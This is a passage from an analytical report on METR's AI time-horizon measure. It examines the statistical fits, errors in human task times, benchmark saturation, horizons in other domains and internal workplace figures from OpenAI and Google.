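In these models, α is an ability score with no reference to human time. Nguyen and Fithian converted the scores from their item-response model into minutes with the formula 2^(u + v·α), choosing u and v to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The converted scores reproduce METR's plot almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match).

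Any two series that rise steadily over several orders of magnitude will match fairly well, especially with two constants to adjust. The result is striking because the horizons from the same item-response model match METR's plot visibly less well than the ability scores do. METR's regression seems to measure general ability on the task collection and then convert it to minutes.

This happens because METR's fit for an AI model uses its results on every task, from seconds to many hours, and the flat stretch is a small part of that range. The invented AI models whose abilities differ by 0.3 have horizons of 2 and 30 minutes under the curved f. If a straight line fitted to the whole range falls by 0.5 per doubling, it puts their horizons only 0.6 doublings apart, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 15.

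Equal multiples on METR's published chart therefore correspond to roughly equal gains in ability, measured in log-odds on these tasks. However, at some of the published horizons, the success rate is not really 50%. For several AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if f is truly curved, the number on the chart should not be called a time horizon, though it may still be a valuable measure of ability.

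Scores calculated without human time show the same regular trend, so the trend does not depend on human time. But a forecaster who extends the trend in ability can express the result in hours only if the conversion from ability to hours still holds at the extrapolated level.

### Five questions for an anchored scale

Capability scores can be based on task annotations other than human time. Nguyen and Fithian describe a general method for any collection of tasks with an outside annotation, such as a length or a price. The analyst estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability from successes and failures, then fits a curve that predicts difficulty from the annotation. An AI model's score is the annotation value at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

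They propose five questions for judging whether such a score measures what people take it to measure:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the score is supposed to be about?
2. Can one number for difficulty and one for ability describe the results well, or do models with more numbers fit significantly better?
3. Does the annotation have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks and captures what matters, and have the researchers measured it well?
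4. Does the annotation predict which tasks AI models find difficult?
5. Does the annotation relate to difficulty in the same way over its whole range, so that equal differences between scores mean the same thing?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes for METR's tasks, and they test the last two, which they call predictiveness and comparability.

Human time predicts success poorly when the success curves are flat. Two AI models might have horizons of 5 and 50 minutes even though each succeeds nearly as often on 50-minute tasks as on 5-minute ones, so the tenfold ratio would exaggerate a small difference. As a rule of thumb, Nguyen and Fithian compare the fitted curve with a line on which half of the variation in difficulty comes from the annotated human time and half from other factors. They consider human time a good predictor if the curve is at least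 as steep as that line. METR's software tasks meet this standard overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes. For other work, such as understanding videos, human time can be a poor predictor across the whole range.

One reanalysis checks whether task lengths are comparable by plotting the chance of success at fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the release dates of the AI models. If the annotated lengths meant the same thing across the whole range, the curves would be evenly spaced. On METR's data, most of the curves are well separated, but those for 4 and 15 minutes almost merge, so a model with a 15-minute horizon is barely more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon.

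The third question is harder to answer from AI results alone, because it concerns the human times themselves and how well METR knows them.

### How far a single horizon can move

In METR's March note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry recalculated the time horizons under many alternative assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changed the most because it is closest to the length of the longest tasks in the collection, and there are few long tasks to constrain the curve.

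| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Rough correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

The second row is odd because an AI model that makes no mistakes on short tasks is strictly better, yet it gets a shorter 50% horizon. The logistic curve implies almost certain success on very easy tasks, so occasional failures on them can be fitted only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. Removing the careless failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter and nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

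Barry tried to avoid this distortion with other curves, including one that never predicts more than 99.5% success and several that assume no particular shape. The standard logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted held-out task families better than any of them. Nguyen and Fithian also use a shared slope, so METR's separate slope for each AI model probably adds more noise than information.

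The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from the five RE-Bench research problems, whose solutions are public. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on several of them than Claude Opus 4.5. On one, training a small chatbot, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

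METR's confidence intervals are wide, and most of the alternative results fall inside them. In METR's January note on limitations, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise, but a lead of 10% or 20% over the previous best still means little.

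### Errors in human times

METR's fit treats the length of each task as exactly known. Barry estimated the uncertainty in these lengths by comparing the times of people who had completed the same task. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Where METR had no successful timing and had to estimate the length, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

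Such noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to land at the top of the range if its time came out too long by chance. To estimate the effect, Barry added artificial noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggests a 50% horizon 25 to 40% shorter. The method is fragile, as Barry stresses, and the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. A simpler test, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowers recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

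*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, carries the uncertainty in the time humans take on tasks through to the doubling time. This widens the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error is more serious, because if the people METR timed were all slower or all faster than they should be, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

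Failed attempts are another source of error. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed longer to finish it, but METR averages only the successful times. According to ErnestScribbler, accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa explains that METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Using arithmetic means instead of geometric means would also lengthen the times by about 25%.

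Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

### Errors in level and errors in rate

The doubling time is so stable because most of these errors multiply all horizons by a similar factor. If H is the true horizon and c is a constant error, then

measured horizon = c · H

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(H) + log₂(c)

The error moves every point on METR's logarithmic chart up or down by the same distance, so the slope of the trend stays the same. An error of a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

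An error that grows with task length behaves differently. Suppose that

measured horizon = c · H^k

log₂(measured horizon) = k · log₂(H) + log₂(c)

The measured slope is k times the true slope, so the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by k. If METR's times were right for one-minute tasks but twice the true length for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, k would be 1.1. A true doubling time of 4 months would then appear as 3.6 months.

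A twofold error changes the doubling time only slightly, because the error is spread over ten doublings. Kwa uses this argument to defend the long-run trend. Task lengths in METR's collection span a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error that depends on task length has little effect on the overall doubling time. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Kwa considers the original paper's most important results to be the slope and the date at which it leads to a horizon of one working month, and considers the horizon of any particular AI model much less important.

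The defence is weaker for the recent trend because the same error is spread over fewer doublings. Suppose the true horizon rises from two to eight hours in eight months, doubling twice, once every four months. If METR records eight-hour tasks as 16-hour tasks but has the two-hour tasks right, the horizon appears to double three times, once every 2.7 months. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in estimating their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, said that about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed.

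Two of the errors that Barry examined do affect the growth rate. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep curves, which lowered the horizons of weak AI models and raised those of strong ones, making the trend slightly too steep. Correcting this cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Noise in the task lengths also makes the trend too steep, because it inflates recent horizons but had little effect on AI models before Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 ten months later, doubling every 3.7 months. With Barry's noise-corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled every 4.9 months. The correction would change a regression on many AI models less than it changes this comparison of two.

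ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias that could change the doubling time. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, k would be below 1, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without knowing who attempted which task, and has asked METR for the data.

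## Headroom and the supply of long tasks

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans shift a model's time horizon, but a shortage of hard tasks can leave the horizon estimate without a usable upper limit. Although a time horizon can be any number of hours, the tasks used to estimate it have a maximum length, and in 2026 the best models' horizons reached the length of METR's longest tasks.

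### How a horizon loses its upper limit

When a benchmark saturates, the leading models' scores usually bunch together. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher without cheating. When a model saturates METR's tasks, its horizon can still rise, but the confidence interval around it becomes very wide.

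Three hypothetical models show why. Their horizons are 3, 12 and 48 hours, and each model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 every time a task doubles in length.

| Human time of task | 3-hour horizon | 12-hour horizon | 48-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 72% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 44% | 72% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 64 hours | 7% | 19% | 44% |

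Suppose a model's true horizon is 12 hours. Four-hour tasks are enough to rule out a horizon of 3 hours, because the model solves 72% of them and a model with a 3-hour horizon would solve 44%. Ruling out a horizon of 48 hours is harder without longer tasks. The success rates for 12-hour and 48-hour horizons differ by 28 points on 16-hour tasks but by only seven points on one-hour tasks, a gap that a few faulty tasks could hide. A collection with many tasks of up to four hours and few longer ones therefore gives a firm lower limit on the horizon but a loose upper limit. If a model solved every task, the results would give no upper limit, since a longer horizon would always fit them slightly better.

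METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from the data, in which some tasks appear several times and others not at all, and fits a new curve to each sample. If a model fails only a handful of tasks, some samples contain hardly any of those tasks. The curves fitted to those samples may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task.

In February 2026, METR's collection had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five, according to Cotra. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, which together equal more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so the part of the interval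 above that length depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. The 14.5-hour figure predates METR's correction of its fit in March. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. The newest models have the widest intervals, and they also have the most influence on whether the trend seems to bend upwards at its end.

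### Time Horizon 1.1

METR had already tried to add headroom in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1. This version kept the original method but enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and dropped some flawed ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Cotra's count of 19 is probably lower because many tasks, including the RE-Bench problems, are exactly eight hours long.

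With the new task collection, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Horizons grow 4.6-fold a year at the slower rate and 6.9-fold at the faster one. Going from 12 hours to one working month of 167 hours would take nearly 21 months at the slower rate and a little over 16 at the faster one. A different selection of tasks can change the estimated growth rate as well as the estimated level.

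The extra headroom lasted only weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded collection as "nearly saturated" and calls for even longer tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had more long tasks than the original, but the longest took about 30 hours. That is 1.3 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, or less than six months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

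On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The usable range ended at about half the length of the longest tasks. METR's page later listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a published horizon. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity, so saturation may not be the cause, but forecasters still had no new points to add to the trend.

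### What longer tasks cost

METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that having one person attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and failed attempts cost money too.

Producing a set of long tasks takes a great deal of labour. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks requires 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours that METR's contractors spent on all the tasks in the original study. At METR's minimum hourly rate, that is $160,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks, and experts in machine learning or security may charge far more. Recruiting people may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. A 160-hour attempt takes four weeks of full-time work, and Lee expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit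 their jobs to take part.

Testing the AI models is quicker. METR runs each model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, which would take roughly a day if nothing went wrong. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the software that runs the tasks breaks, the tasks may need repair, and staff check whether a model has cheated or run out of its token budget (the amount of text it can read and write).

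How long the new tasks would stay useful depends on the pace of progress. Lee estimated that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep METR's test useful for at least a couple more years. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes 3.7 doublings, or about two years at six or seven months per doubling, which is consistent with Lee's estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes just over 13 months. If readings again become unreliable at about half the length of the longest tasks, the new tasks would last about ten months at that faster pace.

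### Whether very long tasks exist

Suitable tasks may be hard to find even with unlimited money. METR counts only indivisible pieces of work as long tasks, and Cotra argues that few very long projects qualify. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and splitting it among several people would not help because each step depends on the last. Writing a simple browser game takes a day and is somewhat easier to split. A month-long software project often goes faster with several people, and a project of several person-years nearly always needs a team.

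If long projects were only collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The horizon would then stop being a useful measure, because a 1,000-hour project would be little harder than an 80-hour one. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested that the calendar time a large team needs would be a better measure of difficulty.

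The long tasks that are easiest to build may also be unrepresentative. AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra estimated in March 2026 that models already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such precisely specified projects, when the best result on METR's tasks was 12 hours. An exact specification makes a task easier to score automatically, but also seems to make the task easier for AI. Adding many tasks of this kind to the long end of the collection would raise the measured horizon without any improvement in the models.

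### Measured and estimated human times

METR can avoid the cost of timing people by having experts estimate how long a task would take. In some cases it uses the time someone needed while checking that the task worked. METR has relied more on these substitutes as its tasks have become longer. In the original study, 12% of the tasks had estimated lengths. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% for Time Horizon 1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times are estimates in the collection METR introduced in November 2026.

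For a single task, an expert estimate of length is much less precise than the average of several timings. By Barry's figures, an expert estimate is within a factor of four of the true length 80% of the time, and a single timing is within a factor of three 80% of the time. The geometric mean of four independent timings would be within a factor of about 1.7 at the same rate, because averaging four values halves the spread on a logarithmic scale.

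Estimating task lengths can still be a better use of a fixed budget than timing them precisely. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a horizon based on three precisely timed tasks could be far off by chance. Thirty tasks with rough lengths would give a steadier result, since random errors in the estimates partly cancel out.

Errors that the estimates share do not cancel out. If experts put every 60-hour task at 30 hours, a model with a true horizon of 60 hours would appear to have one of 30, however many tasks METR added. Researchers can check for this bias by having experts estimate tasks that people have already completed, but most of these are short. Experts who judge a four-hour task well may misjudge one that takes a month. Timing people on even a few of the longest tasks would therefore be more useful than timing the same number of short ones.

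### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Faisal summarises press reports that the longest tasks models can now finish take about a working week, which overstates the 27-hour result. At the reported pace, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in another two months.

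The 27-hour result is hard to place on the same trend as METR's earlier estimates. If the model that achieved it came out eight months after Claude Opus 4.6, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies that Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about six hours on the same scale, half of METR's earlier estimate of 12 hours. A line from 12 hours to 27 would instead give a doubling time of nearly seven months. The discrepancy may come from the different tasks, the new estimates of human time, or an earlier result that was too high, as Barry's correction for noise suggested. Forecasters should therefore fit each trend only to models tested on the same collection of tasks.

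Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This further limits headroom. If a task counts as solved once a model reaches the human standard, a model that barely reaches it gets the same result as one that far exceeds it.

Continuous scores avoid this limit. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. A better model can always try to reduce the time further, so the task has headroom without being longer. But researchers can't convert a 10% faster training run into human hours unless they know how long people needed to achieve the same speed-up.

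The November update also introduced a capability index, the MCI. A capability index can be based on benchmark scores instead of human times, as Epoch AI's is, in which case errors in human times don't affect it. Such an index still needs tasks that the best models fail, because a model that solves every task has no upper limit on its ability score either.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's new collection also includes open-ended work without quick feedback. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

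Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A program can check these attempts within minutes. Choosing a research direction is much harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on this kind of work.

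Models are still improving at the evaluation-design task. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had placed every model "clearly below the bar". These ratings are ordinal, so they rank Opus 5.5 above its predecessors but don't measure the size of the improvement, and a forecaster can't compare it with the next one. METR also has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, called them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". These tasks have the headroom that checkable tasks keep losing, but forecasters have no unit for expressing a growth rate on them.

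## Human time as a measure of difficulty in other work

How well human time predicts a task's difficulty for AI, which Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness, can differ from one kind of work to the next. Researchers have looked for it outside METR's software tasks, in other benchmarks and in ordinary office tasks, and since autumn 2026 AI companies have published figures on their own staff's work.

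### Horizons on nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including tests of science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, operating a computer and driving. It mostly used scores that others had published, and its estimates of how long tasks take humans were rougher than those for METR's own tasks. For competitive programming, it used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long they had typically taken Thomas Kwa when he was practising for job interviews.

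Many of the published results were a single percentage for the whole benchmark, and one number can't determine both a horizon and a slope. In these cases METR assumed that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average slope on its own tasks. It then searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the published one.

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take people 15 minutes, the other half take an hour, and a model scores 75% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that score implies a horizon of two hours, with expected scores of 86% on the short tasks and 65% on the long ones. If the true slope is 1.2, the same overall score implies a horizon of 70 minutes, with expected scores of 94% and 57%. METR found this kind of error when it tried the shortcut on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6. OpenAI's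 o4-mini scored high on the benchmark, and the shortcut gave it a far longer horizon than the detailed results supported.

In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, similar to those on METR's own tasks. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter. Growth rates varied less than the horizons themselves. Horizons in science questions, mathematics and programming doubled every two to six months, and those for operating a computer grew at similar rates. Tesla's driver-assistance software improved most slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains. Outside METR, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes rapid growth, with a doubling time for performance of eight months in some of the areas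 the institute tests.

This is reasonable evidence that METR's trend is not limited to METR's tasks, but all of it except the driving data comes from benchmarks. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real ones, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Researchers may also build benchmarks more often in fields where AI is about to improve. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in any of these benchmarks.

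### When longer tasks are not harder

Human time predicted difficulty poorly on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of the questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long, which would give a model released in 2024 a time horizon of nearly 17 hours.

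A viewer can skip to the relevant part of a video, so the video's length doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer a question about it. METR therefore tried another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the segments relevant to each question. On its 3,000 questions, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the true effect could be zero.

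METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the answer. If a programming task requires a chain of steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes 60% of ten-step tasks, 36% of twenty-step tasks and 13% of forty-step tasks. A question that requires finding three moments in a film has three steps whether the film lasts five minutes or an hour, so the success rate stays at 86%. Human time is a useful measure of difficulty when longer tasks contain more steps that all have to succeed, or are also harder in some other way. METR suspects that the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, for example, are more than just longer versions of the easy ones.

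Price sometimes predicts difficulty no better than video length does. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what the client paid. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble its own software tasks.

The relationship can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its remaining errors may have more to do with faulty questions than with questions that take people a long time. METR considers a time horizon meaningless on a benchmark, and excludes the benchmark from its main analysis, if the log-odds of success fall by less than 0.25 per doubling of human time for most models.

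### Office tasks and the shallow slope

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues studied a much broader range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and kept tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. This gave them 12,078 concrete assignments. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each assignment in writing. People with experience of the job reported how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

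Across all models, 60% of the answers reached that standard, and the success rate hardly depended on length. With the human time t in minutes, the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(t)

The predicted success rate is 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task, so a hundredfold increase in length lowers the rate by only 13 percentage points.

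The log-odds reach 0 at the 50% horizon, where log₁₀(t) = 1.02 / 0.27 ≈ 3.78, so t is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. The 80% horizon requires log-odds of 1.39, which puts it at less than three seconds. Nearly all the tasks in the survey took between six minutes and five days, and none was as short as the 80% horizon. Neither horizon usefully summarizes models that succeed slightly more than half the time on almost everything.

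If a new generation of models raises the log-odds by 0.27 at every length, the success rate on 100-hour tasks rises only from 50% to 57%, but the 50% horizon grows tenfold, to 1,000 hours. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27 when they refitted METR's data. With that slope, the same improvement would lengthen a 100-hour horizon to only 178 hours.

Doubling times are distorted in the same way. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, or 0.03 a month. On the shallow curve, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.08. Less than three months of progress offsets that, and the paper reports a doubling time of 2.7 months. On METR's steeper curve, doubling the length lowers the log-odds by 0.33, so the same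 progress would give a doubling time of about 11 months. The 2.7-month figure therefore doesn't confirm METR's rapid trend. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which they project will reach 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030 if recent progress continues.

A slope of 0.08 per doubling is far below METR's minimum of 0.25. The fit pools many models, which can flatten a curve, but with few exceptions the curves for single models were not much steeper. Random errors in the reported times also can't easily explain the difference from METR's data, because a typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.

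The kind of occupation doesn't seem to explain it either. For computing and mathematical jobs, the slope was −0.29, almost the same as for all jobs. The form of the tasks is a more likely cause. Each task included all the necessary information, and the model replied once, in no more than 700 words, without opening files or running anything. An expert judged whether the reply was acceptable. A week-long software project in METR's collection fails if one essential part doesn't work, while a short written plan for a week-long project can be acceptable with several weak points. The survey probably measures drafting more than carrying out long pieces of work, and human time is a poor measure of difficulty for drafting.

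### Unrealistic tasks and uneven errors

METR's own tasks require doing the work, but critics doubt that they resemble real jobs. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argued that it is impossible to draw meaningful conclusions from them. The tasks involve no other people or competing agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. METR had scored its longer tasks on 16 such features of "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

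Witkin also objects to how METR collected its human times. METR paid its testers by the hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but one of these went only to the fastest person on each task. Most of the testers came from the professional networks of METR's staff, and there were only about three successful timings per task.

METR did not comment before the essay appeared, but its original paper addresses objections of this kind. METR argued there that even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would lead within a decade to AI agents that can do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling it delays a forecast by just under two years.

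Witkin answers that the errors may grow with task length, because specialists might finish a long task much faster than METR's testers did but save little time on a short one. If specialists took as long as the testers on a one-minute task but a tenth as long on a 16-hour task, the range between the two tasks would run from one minute to 96 minutes in specialists' time. That is 6.6 doublings instead of 9.9, so a doubling time of four months would become six.

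That is a fair objection to the measured growth rate, though an error of this size would slow the trend without ending it. Some of the evidence in the essay also suggests an error in the opposite direction. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that these people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone already at work on a project would skip most of that, so the times recorded for short tasks are too long as well, and correcting them would make the trend steeper. The low share of messy tasks that models solved in early 2025 also doesn't show how fast that share is rising.

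In its July 2025 study, METR wrote that it did not know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Records of real work could show which it is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's researchers give them. An AI classifier judges from the record of each session whether the agent succeeded, and the human time is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In the preceding six months, a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

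The main comparison in a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), counts only tasks that agents complete without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

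Google's internal figures come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name. The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research inside the company, and concludes that people are still involved in the work even though parts of it are becoming automated.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares both companies' figures with benchmark-based horizons on 21 November. At 80% success, the same models' benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations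 of METR's chart predict.

For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons rather than using a METR measurement, and the relationship behind that conversion may be changing. METR's results suggest that 26.7 hours is too long. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the 80% horizon would be roughly five to seven hours. That is 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's figure of 33 is much more credible than 133.

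### Level or growth rate

OpenAI's two bands of task length allow a rough check on both the level and the growth rate. If the tasks in each band sit at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
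| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The gap in level also exists at 50%, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the internal figure.

Much of that gap may come from differences in how well the people whose time is used know the project. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own check. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, an internal horizon of 2 hours and 13 minutes would correspond to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes METR's 27 hours. That factor comes from a handful of issues in one organisation's code, so this shows only that the two results could be compatible.

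Real work is also harder in ways that human completion time doesn't measure. Researchers sometimes give an agent a task that is badly specified or impossible. Naam discusses this problem, which matters most at the 80% success threshold. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's finding that models remain weak at tasks requiring judgement also suggests that human time is an incomplete measure of difficulty.

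The evidence on growth is less clear. The implied 50% horizon doubled every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's 3.6 months but well within the range for other benchmarks. The implied 80% horizon doubled only every 19 months, which agrees with Naam. The two rates differ because the curve became flatter, and slightly worse results on long tasks would have made the 80% horizon appear to grow much faster. If agents had completed 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes, with a doubling time of about five months instead of 19. Both bands of task length lie far above 15 minutes, so success rates on short tasks would be much better evidence for an 80% horizon.

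Changes in what researchers delegate could also produce a trend in success rates. EconoTimes reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If agents did equal numbers of both tasks, their overall success rate would be 52%. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 66% with no improvement in the models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the reported gains. Success rates can also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

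The workplace figures therefore establish that the internal horizon is much shorter than the benchmark horizon, but not that it grows at a different rate. A difference in growth rate would matter far more to a forecaster. If the internal 50% horizon is 12 times shorter than the benchmark horizon and grows at METR's rate, it reaches any given length about 13 months later. The 80% horizon would take about two years to go from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day if it doubled every five months, and between seven and eight years if it doubled every 19 months.

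## Forecasts compared with later models

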